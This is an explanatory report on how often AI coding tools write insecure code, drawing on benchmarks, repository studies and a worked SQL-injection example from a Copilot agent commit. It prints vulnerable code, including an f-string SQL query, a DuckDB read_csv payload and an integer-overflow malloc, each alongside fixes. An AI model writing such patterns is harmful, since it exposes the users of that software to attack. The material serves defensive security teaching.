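# Security flaws in AI-assisted code and developers' trust in AI coding tools: what surveys and repository data show

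## What counts as insecure code, and how is it detected?

AI coding tools are programs that use a language model to write, change or explain software. They spread among professional programmers in the early 2020s. People now often claim both that insecure code is rising with AI use and that developers' trust in the tools is falling.

"Insecure code is rising" can mean that the average line has more flaws than before, or that the rate of flaws is unchanged but the tools produce far more lines. "Flaw" can mean a scanner's warning, a working attack or an entry in a public database, so counts of flaws can measure very different things. The claim about developers' trust comes from surveys, where the meaning of "trust" depends on what the question asked about, such as the accuracy of the output.

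### From line completion to coding agents

GitHub released Copilot in 2021 as a completion tool that suggested the next line or few lines in the editor, which the programmer accepted with a keypress. Chat tools such as ChatGPT came next. The programmer describes a problem in ordinary language and copies over whatever seems useful from the code the tool returns. A coding agent does the whole task. It opens files, edits several of them, runs commands and returns a finished change. Claude Code, Devin and newer versions of Copilot work this way. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, describe agents that prepare such changes across entire projects with very little human involvement.

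The shift from code completion to agents matters for security because it changes when a person looks at the code. A programmer using completion sees each line as it arrives, while one using an agent may first see the code as a finished change across many files. The kind of tool also affects what one can say about who wrote the code. AI-written code is code that a language model produced, even if a person edited it later. AI-assisted code comes from a person who had an AI coding tool available, and it may mix AI-written and human-written lines that can't be told apart.

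A repository stores a project's files and their history. Each recorded set of changes is a commit, with an author, a date and a short message, and anyone with access can compare the files before and after it. A pull request is a proposal to add one or more commits to the main version of the project. Other people can comment and ask for changes before someone with the authority to do so merges or rejects it.

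### Weaknesses, vulnerabilities and CVEs

The standard vocabulary comes from MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of mistakes in software and hardware. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* defines a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. A vulnerability is an instance of one or more weaknesses in a specific product, which an attacker can exploit to do harm. MITRE (2025) counted 943 weaknesses in the catalogue, each with its own number.

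MITRE's *2009 faq* (2009), an older explanation, distinguishes weaknesses from vulnerabilities more bluntly. A weakness is a general type of developer error, considered apart from its context, and sometimes has no bearing on security. It can become a vulnerability if it is in deployed software where attackers can reach it and other conditions hold.

CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, the catalogue has one record for each vulnerability, and partner organisations around the world assign and publish the records. Informally, "a CVE" means the flaw itself, as OpenSSF's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)* notes. Many CVE records can involve the same type of weakness, and a project can easily contain hundreds of weaknesses, a few vulnerabilities and no CVE records.

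Many studies also refer to the OWASP Top 10, a list of the most critical security risks in web applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project. The current edition dates from November 2025 and, as CPO Magazine's *OWASP Top 10 2025* reports, is the first update since 2021. OWASP maps each of its broad categories to a set of CWE numbers. Injection, in which an attacker enters commands where only data should go, topped the list for most of its history. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026) notes that broken access control, which lets users see or do things they have no permission for, has ranked first in the last two editions.

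### A worked example: the table name in Data Formulator

Liu and colleagues, who scanned commits that AI tools had signed in public repositories, illustrate SQL injection, number 89 in MITRE's catalogue, with a commit Copilot made to Data Formulator. This open-source program from Microsoft lets users load a table, derive further tables from it and draw charts. In January 2026 a maintainer gave Copilot, working as an agent, a feature request from users who wanted to replace the original data after making their charts and have the program recompute everything that depended on it. The pull request on GitHub (2026) shows Copilot's commits, including the one Liu and colleagues use, and the discussion that followed.

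SQL is the language in which programs put questions to a database. The new function, which GitHub displays in full, runs on the server when a user's browser sends it a request. It begins by reading that request:

```python
data = request.get_json()
```

Everything in `data` comes from the sender. Normally the program's own web page fills it in, but anyone who can reach the server can write such a request by hand. For each derived table that needs recomputing, the function then takes from the request the names of the tables it depends on:

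```python
source_table_names = derived_info['source_tables']
```

No line compares these names with the tables that really exist. The function goes through them one by one. Where a name belongs to the table that the user has just replaced, it uses the new rows from the request. For any other name it asks the database:

```python
result = db.execute(f"SELECT * FROM {source_name}").fetchdf()
```

The `f` before the quotation mark makes Python insert the value of `source_name` into the text. If the value is `sales`, the database receives `SELECT * FROM sales`, which returns the whole sales table. This is the intended behaviour, so a quick test of the feature would pass.

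Python pastes in whatever the sender supplied, though, and it need not be a name. The database here is DuckDB, which can read files as if they were tables. A sender could put this in place of a table name:

```sql
read_csv('/srv/private/salaries.csv')
```

The result is a valid query that reads a file from the server's disk, unless the operator has disabled this. DuckDB's *safe mode*, a restricted setting for its command-line program, blocks `read_csv` from external files for this sort of reason. The function passes the data from the query to Python code that also arrived in the request, then returns that code's output to the sender. If the code returned its input unchanged, the sender would receive the file's contents.

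According to MITRE's *CWE-89*, SQL injection is possible because SQL makes no real distinction between instructions and data. In the entry's example, a search box lets users look up their own items by name. A user who types `name' OR 'a'='a` instead of an item's name gets back every item in the database, whoever owns it, because the altered condition is true of all of them.

As a precaution, Copilot's code runs the Python from the request in a separate process, with restrictions that, according to the pull request, block file writes and other dangerous operations. But the SQL query runs outside that process, so the restrictions don't apply to it.

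The function opens a database tied to the sender's own session, so naming a different table would not by itself expose another user's data. The danger is in what else a query can reach, which depends on the installation. Someone who runs Data Formulator alone on a laptop could only attack their own machine, but on a server that many people share, the same line could expose files that none of them should see. The code is enough to show the weakness, but whether it amounts to a vulnerability depends on where the code runs. Liu and colleagues describe it as a potential route for SQL injection that works if an attacker can control the table name.

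The usual cure for SQL injection is a prepared statement. The programmer writes the query with a placeholder, as in `WHERE user_name = ?`, and sends the value separately, so that the database always treats it as data. That does not work here. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* lists table names among the parts of a query that a placeholder cannot stand for. Its advice is to take such names from the program's own code or, failing that, to accept only names from a list of expected ones. Since Data Formulator's tables vary from user to user, the list would have to come from the database:

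```python
known = {row[0] for row in db.execute("SHOW TABLES").fetchall()}
if source_name not in known:
    raise ValueError("unknown table")
safe_name = source_name.replace('"', '""')
result = db.execute(f'SELECT * FROM "{safe_name}"').fetchdf()
```

The first line collects the names of the existing tables, and the next two reject anything else, including the `read_csv` trick. The last two put the name in quotation marks and double any quotation mark inside it, in case an existing table's name contains an attack. A cautious operator would also restrict the database itself. *DuckDB Security Constraints for Untrusted Query Execution* (Willison, 2026) shows how to make DuckDB read-only, cut off its access to files and the network, and lock those settings so that a malicious query cannot undo them. Liu and colleagues report that the maintainer of the real project removed the unsafe query after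 several weeks.

### Static analysis and its errors

Static analysis tools examine code without running it. Research on AI-written code often uses Semgrep and GitHub's CodeQL. The simplest rules look for risky patterns, such as any call to `execute` that contains a string assembled from parts. More complex rules track how data moves through the program. For example, they mark `request.get_json()` as a place where outside input enters and `db.execute()` as a place where it can do damage, and raise a warning if the input can get from one to the other without passing a recognised check.

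A scanner's great advantage is that it can check thousands of files without anyone setting up the programs to run. Scanning is also useful for studying commits. Liu and colleagues run Semgrep on each file before and after a commit, and attribute to the commit only new warnings on lines it changed.

A false positive is a warning that has no security consequence or calls for no change to the code. According to MITRE's entry on SQL injection, a common cause is that the tool fails to recognise that the program already validates its input. The repaired code above could well trigger a false positive because it still pastes a name into a query, and a rule that matches only the form of the call would miss the check two lines earlier.

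Some code is flagged as insecure even though it can't be exploited as written. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, Copilot wrote a line that runs a system command with the option `shell=True`, which is dangerous when outside text gets into the command. The command in their listing is a fixed string, so an attacker can't inject anything, but the warning is reasonable because a later edit could change that. Liu and colleagues call such patterns "security debt", and their totals combine them with flaws that an attacker could use immediately.

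The opposite error, a false negative, is a real flaw that the scanner misses. This can happen when the code reaches the database through a custom function or an outside library that the scanner cannot follow. Missing permission checks are even harder to detect, because there may be no suspicious line to find. MITRE describes a program that looks up a message by a number stored in the user's browser. Forcing the value to be a number prevents injection, but a user who edits the number can still read somebody else's message unless the program also checks that the user has permission to read it. Scanners also use different rules, so two of them can give different totals for the same code.

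### Exploit tests, human review and disclosure

An exploit-based test runs the program and attacks it. For Data Formulator, a tester could place a harmless file on the server, send a request with the `read_csv` expression as a table name, and look for the file's contents in the reply. Finding them would be strong evidence that the flaw is real, so false positives are rare if the test setting resembles real use. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the code is secure, since the tester may have tried the wrong input or never reached the faulty part of the program. Testers also have to get the software running and write an attack for each kind of flaw, so these tests usually cover small, prepared tasks.

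Human reviewers can assess things a scanner cannot, such as who should be allowed to use a function. But MITRE warns that manual analysis may not cover enough of the code in the time available, especially where a reviewer has to consider every possible input. In the Data Formulator pull request, the maintainer read Copilot's work closely. He or she called the new function incorrect and asked Copilot to restructure it, drop an unnecessary update and grey out a button for certain tables, but none of those comments concerned the table name in the query.

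Researchers, users or attackers find some flaws only after release. CERT/CC's *What is CVE?* explains that the finder can request a CVE number from the vendor, if the vendor is authorised to assign them, or from MITRE. According to TechTarget's *What is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)?*, a flaw qualifies only if it can be fixed independently of others, the vendor acknowledges that it harms security, and it affects a single codebase.

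A CVE record is therefore better evidence of a real problem than a scanner's warning, but the CVE catalogue is a poor measure of how many flaws exist. It leaves out flaws that nobody has found and flaws that developers fixed without announcing them, and it grows when more people look for flaws, even if the software is no worse. Because a record describes only the flaw and the product it affects, someone has to go back through the project's commits to learn whether a person or an AI tool wrote the faulty line.

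## How often do AI models write insecure code on test tasks?

In laboratory tests, researchers give a language model a programming task and check the code it returns for flaws. They know that the model wrote the code, and they can give the same task to many models and repeat it when new ones come out. However, the failure rate depends at least as much on which tasks the researchers choose as on the model. Published failure rates range from about a quarter to more than four fifths.

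### The first Copilot tests

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, a study often cited in later work, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) tested GitHub Copilot soon after its release. They worked from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. For each one they tested, they wrote part of a small program and stopped where the next few lines could easily go wrong, such as just before building a database query from user input. Copilot then completed each program many times.

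The 89 scenarios yielded 1,689 programs, and Pearce and colleagues judged about 40% of them vulnerable. Blain and Noiseux (2026) point out in *Broken by Default* that the team covered 18 types of weakness and looked for known patterns in the code, without proving that an attack would succeed.

The 40% figure is for an older version of Copilot. Majdinasab and colleagues set out to replicate the study in 2023 and found vulnerabilities in about 27% of Copilot's code, according to Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*.

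### Veracode's eighty tasks

More recently, Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning software, has claimed that AI models introduce a security flaw in 44% of cases. It published its first results, for more than 100 models, in July 2025 and has repeated the test several times. Its *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025) describes the method in detail.

Veracode's test has 80 tasks, five for each combination of four weaknesses and four programming languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python). The weaknesses are SQL injection, the use of a broken or outdated cryptographic method, cross-site scripting and log injection. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a web page to include their own script, which then runs in other visitors' browsers. Log injection lets an attacker forge entries in a program's record of its activity, for instance by inserting a line break.

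Each task is a single function with part of its body missing and a comment describing what belongs there. In Veracode's example, a Python function opens a database, and the comment asks for all columns of the `users` table where the `id` matches the one the user supplied. A model could fill the gap in either of these ways:

```python
cursor.execute(f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = {user_id}")
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = ?", (user_id,))
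```

Both lines return the right row in an ordinary test. The first repeats the mistake Copilot made in Data Formulator, and the second avoids it with a placeholder.

The prompt contains only the unfinished code and an instruction to complete it. Veracode leaves out any mention of security because, it argues, programmers concentrate on what the code should do and don't always notice that a request has security implications. The company compiles the code where necessary, excludes anything that fails to compile, and runs its own scanner on the rest. It did not review the results by hand because it chose weaknesses that the scanner detects accurately. It also did not test whether the code worked, but a manual check of a small sample found very few cases where code was secure only because it left out what the comment asked for.

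Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), the press release for its July 2026 report, gives an average security pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models, compared with 55% in the 2025 report. Nearly all the code now compiles, so the 44% that fails is almost entirely code that runs but contains one of the four weaknesses. The press release recommends several of Veracode's own products as the remedy.

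The results vary far more by weakness and language than by year. The table compares the 2025 report with Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026).

| Average security pass rate | 2025 report | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure cryptography | 86% | 86% |
| SQL injection | 80% | 82% |
| Cross-site scripting | 14% | 15% |
| Log injection | 12% | 13% |
| Python | 62% | 62% |
| JavaScript | 57% | 57% |
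| C# | 55% | 58% |
| Java | 29% | 29% |

Veracode's July 2026 figures for the four weaknesses and for Python and Java are all within a point of the spring figures.

None of the four weaknesses therefore has a rate close to the 55% or 56% average. Models avoid two of them more than 80% of the time and the other two less than 20% of the time. With a different mix of the same tasks, Veracode could have reported almost any average between 12% and 87%.

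Veracode's explanation for the split is convincing. A placeholder is the right choice for a database query wherever the value comes from, so a model can learn to use one every time. Text that goes into a web page or a log needs cleaning only if an outsider could have written it, and a model can't tell from an isolated function where the data came from. A careful human who saw only that function would also have to guess or clean everything, so the low scores on these tasks are partly due to missing context.

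Models do badly in Java even on SQL injection, which makes the Java results harder to explain. Veracode suspects that much of the public Java code in the models' training data was written before programmers took that attack seriously, but its test can't check this.

The company's averages are also inconsistent. In the July 2026 results, models specialised for coding averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%, so no mixture of the two groups can produce the headline average of 56%. The four language averages cover equal numbers of tasks, yet their overall average is also about 51% in both columns of the table. The headline and the breakdowns probably cover different sets of models. The discrepancy is too small to change the general picture, but too large for a move from 55% to 56% to mean much.

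### The best models on Veracode's test

The 2026 round added 11 new models, according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 68%. GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 followed at 62% each, according to Underhill's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (2026). Six of the 11 scored between 50% and 53%, and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max scored lowest, at 50%.

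Model size made almost no difference to how often the code was secure. Models that work through a problem in intermediate text before they answer wrote secure code on an average of 56% of tasks, against 51% for the others. Veracode suggests that this extra step works like an internal code review. The clearest evidence that reasoning helps came in October 2025, when GPT-5 Mini scored 72% and GPT-5 scored 70%, while GPT-5-chat, the version without reasoning, scored 52%.

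Reasoning alone can't explain the gain, though. In spring 2026 Veracode found that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-4.1, an older model without reasoning that had scored 59%. Veracode speculates that OpenAI may have trained the first GPT-5 models on security problems. If so, their gain came from the training material rather than from reasoning itself.

Small differences between the top scores deserve little weight. A summary sheet for Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) includes the line "Even the best got worse" because the top score fell from 72% to 68%. That is a difference of about three tasks out of 80, and the two scores belong to different models.

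In August 2026, Veracode tested GPT-5.6 Sol and published the results in *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model*. The model scored 70% overall, two points above GPT-5.5, and 85% on Python, up from 70%. Python has only 20 tasks, so the 15-point gain amounts to three more secure answers. The overall gain is only one or two answers, and the JavaScript score did not change, so Sol must have done slightly worse than GPT-5.5 in C# or Java. Veracode says the Python gain must be "read narrowly".

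### Code that has to work and resist attack

Veracode sets short tasks and grades the code with a scanner. Other researchers set larger tasks, run the finished program and then attack it. They usually report the share of tasks on which the code works and the share on which it also withstands the attacks. A security score alone would favor code that doesn't work, because a program that does nothing is hard to break into.

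Vero and colleagues (2025), in *BaxBench*, applied this to the server side of web applications. They wrote 28 specifications and had models build each one in 14 web frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. One set of tests checks whether the application meets its specification, and another carries out real attacks on it. OpenAI's o1 produced working code most often, on 62% of tasks. On average, Vero and colleagues could break into about half of each model's working programs, and no model produced code that was both correct and secure on much more than a third of the tasks. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and they did worse in the less popular frameworks.

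SusVibes tests coding agents on tasks closer to everyday work. To build it, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, started with over 20,000 commits that fixed vulnerabilities in open-source projects. They kept Python projects in which the fix came with new tests, since those tests could show whether the vulnerability was gone. They then took the version before the fix, deleted the flawed feature, and had an AI agent write a plain-language request for it with no hint of the security problem. The agent under test receives the project and the request, and has to rebuild the feature.

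A task qualified only if the original flawed code passed the ordinary tests and failed the security tests, and the repaired code passed both. People also read every security test and rewrote any that would have rejected a safe solution just because it differed from the original fix. The final set has 186 tasks covering 79 types of weakness. A typical solution takes 175 lines, in a project of more than 200,000 lines.

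One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites in Python. The agent has to write the function that checks a password at login. Because checking a password takes measurable time, the safe version does a dummy calculation even when an account has no usable password, so that all failed logins take about equally long. SWE-agent, a program that lets a model read, edit and run a project's files, used Claude 4 Sonnet to write a version that returns immediately when there is no usable password. This version passes the functional tests, but an attacker can find out which usernames exist by timing failed logins. A scanner could easily miss the flaw because no line looks dangerous.

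Zhao and colleagues tested four models in three agent programs. The table shows five of the 12 combinations. Its last row is a later result from Endor Labs, a company that sells software security tools.

| Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.1% | 12.9% | 35% |
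| OpenHands, Gemini 3 Pro | 50.5% | 10.8% | 21% |
| OpenHands, Kimi K2 | 36.0% | 9.1% | 25% |
| Claude Code, Claude 4 Sonnet | 41.4% | 5.9% | 14% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

Claude 4 Sonnet's results varied widely between agent programs, which is a reason to treat each score as describing a model and agent program together, not the model alone. Security also did not improve in proportion to programming ability. In SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro solved twice as many tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on tasks that both could solve, its share of secure answers was only 1.3 times as high. In the other two agent programs, the newer model was no more secure than the older one.

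Endor Labs ranks commercial agents on its own version of SusVibes, described in *AI Code Security Benchmark*. This version has 200 tasks, so its scores are not strictly comparable with those of Zhao and colleagues. On this version, Claude Sonnet 4 produced working and secure code on 7.8% of tasks in a February 2026 run. Later, *GPT-5.5 Sets a New Code Security Record* reported 23.5% for GPT-5.5 and 22.9% for Claude Opus 4.7, both in the Cursor editor, with a margin of error of two or three points. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and *Fable 5.1 Takes the Top Spot* reports its score of 37.4%, shown in the table. None of these figures covers models from the last three months of 2026.

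Security on this test has improved a great deal within a year, but more than half of the working solutions from the best combination still have the flaw. Veracode's average stayed flat, which may be partly because its tests use isolated functions, where a model can't trace where a piece of data comes from as an agent with access to the whole project can.

Some of the improvement could come from memorization. The real fixes are public, so a model may be reproducing them from its training data. Endor Labs confirmed a substantial amount of such recall in the previous model, Fable 5. It checks its runs for cheating, but such checks may miss some cases.

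### A solver in place of a scanner

Blain and Noiseux, the founders of Cobalt AI, replaced the scanner with a solver, which searches for values that make a logical formula true. Their analysis software, COBALT, combines pattern matching with the solver Z3. They gave 500 prompts to each of seven models, producing 3,500 programs. The prompts were split equally among memory allocation, integer arithmetic, authentication, cryptography and the handling of outside input.

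A recurring example is this line of C, which reserves memory for `n` whole numbers of four bytes each:

```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

In 32-bit arithmetic, a result of 2³² or more wraps round and starts again from zero. Blain and Noiseux use Z3 to look for a value of `n` that makes 4 × `n` smaller than `n`, and one answer is 2³⁰ + 1. Four times that is 2³² + 4, which wraps round to 4. The program would reserve four bytes and then try to store over a billion numbers there, overwriting the memory next to them.

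COBALT reported at least one vulnerability in 55.8% of the programs. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the highest rate, at 62.4%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest, at 48.4%, slightly below Claude Haiku 4.5's. Rates ranged from 25% for cryptography to 87% for integer arithmetic. The solver confirmed 1,055 findings, about 30 for every 100 programs, and the rest depend on pattern matching. Blain and Noiseux left out the most capable models of the time, partly to save money.

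Blain and Noiseux describe the confirmed findings as "formally proven", but the solver proves only that a bad value of `n` exists if `n` can be anything and the arithmetic has 32 bits. It does not prove that an attacker can choose `n`. On most current computers, this calculation uses 64 bits, and the value above does not make it wrap round. They built attacks for seven findings, and six worked, including an SQL injection that pulled a made-up credit card number out of a test database. Seven hand-picked cases are not enough to estimate how many of the 1,055 findings an attacker could use.

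Blain and Noiseux also ran ordinary scanners on a smaller batch of 250 programs. Semgrep and Bandit together flagged 7.6% of them, and CodeQL flagged none of the 90 programs with a solver-confirmed flaw. They conclude that scanners can't detect this class of mistake. Another possibility is that scanner makers don't want a warning on every unguarded multiplication, since C code is full of them. In either case, studies that rely on CodeQL and studies that rely on Z3 can reach opposite conclusions about the same program.

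### Instructions, revision and fine-tuning

Most of the tests above don't ask for secure code. To see whether asking helps, Blain and Noiseux repeated 50 of their prompts with an added instruction to follow security best practice and guard against integer overflow. Across five models, the average rate of vulnerable programs fell from 64.8% to 60.8%. Mistral Large improved by 12 points and GPT-4o by eight, Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed the same, and Llama 3.3 70B got slightly worse. With 50 prompts per model, a two-point change is a single program. Memory-allocation flaws remained about as common, even though the instruction included a warning about overflow.

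More specific security advice leads to slightly more secure solutions but fewer working ones. The SusVibes scores were measured with a general reminder to consider security. Zhao and colleagues also tried two stronger versions with SWE-agent and Claude 4 Sonnet. In one, the agent first picked the weaknesses that might apply from a list of types. The number of tasks with working and secure code rose from 22 to 27 out of 186, but the number with working code, secure or not, fell from 106 to 93. In the other, the researchers told the agent which type of weakness the task contained. The agent then produced working code for 103 tasks, but that code was secure in only 28 of them.

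When the agent had to find the risk itself, it named about seven types of risk per task and often missed the right one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it became more alert to attacks but neglected ordinary requirements, so some solutions that had been correct and secure stopped working.

Having a model revise its code looks more promising than warning it about flaws beforehand, at least when the model is told what is wrong. Jahromi and colleagues cite an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which Copilot Chat, given CodeQL's warnings, fixed 55.5% of the weaknesses at best. The gains are smaller without a scanner. Jahromi and colleagues also cite a study by Yan and colleagues, in which models cut vulnerabilities by 28% at best when they looked for flaws in finished code and repaired them, compared with 17% at best when they wrote hints for themselves before starting.

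Blain and Noiseux asked models to review the security of flawed programs the models themselves had written. The models recognised 70 of 89 (78.7%) as vulnerable. GPT-4o caught 12 of 18 and Mistral Large caught all 17. Blain and Noiseux take this as evidence that models have the knowledge but fail to use it when they write code. However, every program in the experiment was flawed, so a model that called all code vulnerable would have had a perfect score. We would also need the rate of false alarms on secure code to judge how reliable the reviews are.

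More rounds of revision do not make code more secure if none of them tests security. The agents in SusVibes could run their code, look at the result and change it, for up to 200 steps. Running the code shows an agent whether the feature works, but not whether an attacker could exploit differences in how long it takes to respond, unless the agent thinks of that attack and tests for it.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on selected examples, in this case secure code. Jahromi and colleagues compared it with three prompting methods on GPT-4.1, GPT-5, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a version of DeepSeek-R1. They used ten scenarios in four languages and counted weaknesses with CodeQL. They found that fine-tuning reduced weaknesses the most, by about 80% on average compared with the next best method. It also costs more than rewording a prompt.

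All four methods eliminated SQL injection in these scenarios. They were much less effective against missing checks on user input and missing limits on how often a user may send requests. Some repairs also introduced new weaknesses, often because the code a model added to clean up input was itself faulty. The pattern resembles Veracode's, in that models can learn a fix when one standard replacement is always safe but struggle when the right answer depends on the rest of the program.

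### What a 44% failure rate means

Veracode selected its test tasks because each can go wrong in one of four ways. Most functions in a real program never build a database query, encrypt anything or write a user's input into a page, so these mistakes can't occur in them. The test result therefore does not support the claim in Veracode's summary sheet that the "44% failure rate applies to half a codebase", which relies on an estimate that AI now writes about half of all committed code.

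The share of code that counts as insecure depends on whether one counts test tasks, functions or whole programs. Suppose, as an invented example, that a program has 1,000 functions and that 30 of them involve a choice like the ones in the test. If a model got 44% of those 30 wrong, about 13 functions would contain a weakness, or 1.3% of the total. The program as a whole would still count as insecure, because an attacker may need only one weakness.

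Real projects also differ from the test in ways that could raise or lower the rate. Many web frameworks automatically clean text before displaying it, which prevents most cross-site scripting whatever the model writes. Commercial tools add standing instructions, and people or scanners may check the code before release. Veracode tested models without any of this. But Veracode also expects a model that is given insecure queries from elsewhere in a project to copy their style, which would raise the rate in an old codebase. Some of the flagged code would also do no harm in use, such as a function that fails to clean log entries that no outsider can influence.

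Most of these tests lack a human baseline, the same measurement on comparable code that people wrote without AI. Programmers make all of these mistakes too, and the models learned them from programmers' code. Only experiments in which people attempt the same tasks can show whether 44% is worse than usual. The human result in SusVibes can't serve as a comparison, because Zhao and colleagues included a task only if the original programmer's version had failed the security tests. The original programmers therefore score zero on all 186 features.

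## How do researchers tell which code an AI wrote?

In a laboratory test, researchers know which model wrote the code because they asked it to. In a public repository they have to work it out, and the method they choose affects what they find about security. They can look for marks that AI tools leave in commit records. These are usually reliable, but most AI use leaves none. They can also look for the tools' configuration files, which show that a project adopted a tool, but not which code the tool wrote. Classifiers that look for signs of AI in the style of the code can label any code, but they make many mistakes.

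### Marks in the commit record

Coding agents often sign their work. Claude Code, for example, can add this line to a commit message:

```
Co-authored-by: Claude <noreply@anthropic.com>
```

Liu and colleagues search for such co-author lines and also check each commit's submitting account, author name and author email address for signs of an AI tool. They leave out commits with none of these signs.

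In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories and checked samples of the results by hand. All 184 commits they checked from agents' own accounts were genuine. Marks in commit messages were less reliable: 75% were genuine in a snapshot from October 2025 and about 90% in one from April 2026. Searches of author names also matched people named Claude.

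The bigger problem is that such searches miss commits. Most Claude Code users commit under their own names, so a search for the agent's own account finds only 3.3% of the Claude Code commits that Khosravani and Mockus found by combining methods (28,154 of 850,157). A faulty search pattern can miss an even larger share. Their first pattern for Replit, an app-building service, matched four commits in the October 2025 snapshot, while the corrected one matched 312,705.

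Nobody knows how many AI-written commits have no mark. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, note that Claude Code users can replace the signature with any text they like, and Cursor users can switch it off. Visual Studio Code, a widely used editor, changed its default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases. A jump in signed commits could therefore come from a new default rather than more AI use.

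Code completion leaves almost no trace in commits. In December 2024, Khosravani and Mockus found Copilot's configuration file in 92,276 projects but could identify Copilot in fewer than 0.5% of commits.

Counting signed pull requests gives different results from counting signed commits. OpenAI's Codex appears in 814,522 pull requests in AIDev, a public catalogue of agents' pull requests, but Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 Codex commits. The reverse is true of Claude Code, which has 5,137 pull requests and 850,157 commits. Khosravani and Mockus attribute the low Codex commit count to projects often combining all the commits in a Codex pull request into a single new one when they merge it, which erases the signature.

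Whether researchers search pull requests or commits also affects the kinds of work they sample. Devin leaves traces in both, and new features make up 45% of its pull requests but only 21% of its commits. Bug fixes make up 27% of its pull requests and 46% of its commits. A study of pull requests and a study of commits could therefore report different flaw rates for the same tool only because they sampled different kinds of work.

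### What "human" means in these studies

Most studies count a commit as human-written if it has no mark of AI use. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that shows why this is unreliable. It changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, and no commit in it had an agent's signature, so a study based on signatures would count all of it as human-written. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said that AI had only helped with autocompletion. Horikawa and colleagues also cite a check of 6,618 pull requests labelled as human in AIDev, which found that 5% named an AI agent in their text.

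Researchers can also use logs of people's sessions with AI tools to look for AI use that commit records may miss. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, found no commits recorded as AI-authored in 117 of 205 repositories with such logs. Some of those developers may only have asked questions, but others could have committed the tool's code as their own. The logs also include mistakes that never reach a commit. When Claude wrote a 21,000-line program for Leith, it made an error that the program's tests caught before the commit on 14.3% of the occasions when it generated code.

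Counting unmarked AI code as human makes AI and human code look more alike than they are. Researchers can avoid this by using human code from before AI tools existed, but programming habits change. Horikawa and colleagues compared human commits in the same repositories from 2020–21 and 2025–26 and found that commit messages had grown longer and that commits changed more lines per file. They recommend comparing agents with people from the same period and accept that the human group will contain some hidden AI work.

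Commits with marks of AI use are still a small share of the total. In *LLMVul*, Farhad and Dass (2026) found such marks in 7,018 of 321,080 commits (2.2%) to C and C++ projects between November 2022 and September 2026. They counted both co-author lines that a tool inserted and phrases that a developer typed, such as "generated with ChatGPT". Commits with tool-inserted lines supplied 89% of the functions in their collection.

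### Configuration files

Many AI tools read standing instructions from a file in the project. Claude Code reads `CLAUDE.md`, and Cursor has used `.cursorrules`. Developers usually store these files with the code, so researchers can find them even when no commit credits the tool. They can also use the date a file first appears as the starting point for a before-and-after comparison, as one study of Cursor's effect on code quality does.

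An AI tool's configuration file may remain in a project after developers stop using the tool, and it doesn't show who wrote a particular line. Khosravani and Mockus found Claude configuration files in 21,078 projects, and 63.6% of those also had at least one commit with Claude's signature. Developers on the other projects may have used Claude without including its signature in commits, or may have added the file without ever using Claude.

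Searching for configuration files misses most use of some tools. The December 2024 archive contained only four from Aider, a command-line tool. But Aider also adds its name to the author's name in commits, and a search for that found 25,215 commits by 355 developers.

### Classifiers

A classifier is a program that learns from examples of human-written and AI-written code, then scores new code. It flags code that scores above a chosen threshold as AI-written. Recall is the share of AI-written code that the classifier catches. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written code that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged code that an AI wrote, and it depends on how common AI-written code is.

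Horikawa and colleagues trained classifiers on signed and unsigned commits from 1,226 repositories after removing the signatures. About 5.9% of the commits in their test came from agents. Their best classifier caught half of these, but only a third of the commits it flagged were agents' work. Out of 10,000 commits, about 590 would come from agents, and the classifier would catch 293 of them. It would also flag about 590 human commits. That is only 6% of the human commits, but it is most of the flagged group because humans wrote far more of the commits than agents did. Some of these apparent errors may be agents' commits that nobody signed, so the real precision could be somewhat higher.

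The classifier also relied mostly on the commit message rather than the code, because Claude Code typically writes 73 words where people in the same repositories write 10. A common measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen AI sample higher than a randomly chosen human one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best classifier reached 0.859 with messages and code, and 0.716 with code alone. When the researchers compared Claude Code's commits with human commits of similar size in the same project, the score from code alone fell to 0.533. Asking a language model, GPT-6 Sol, to judge the commits worked no better than the best simple methods.

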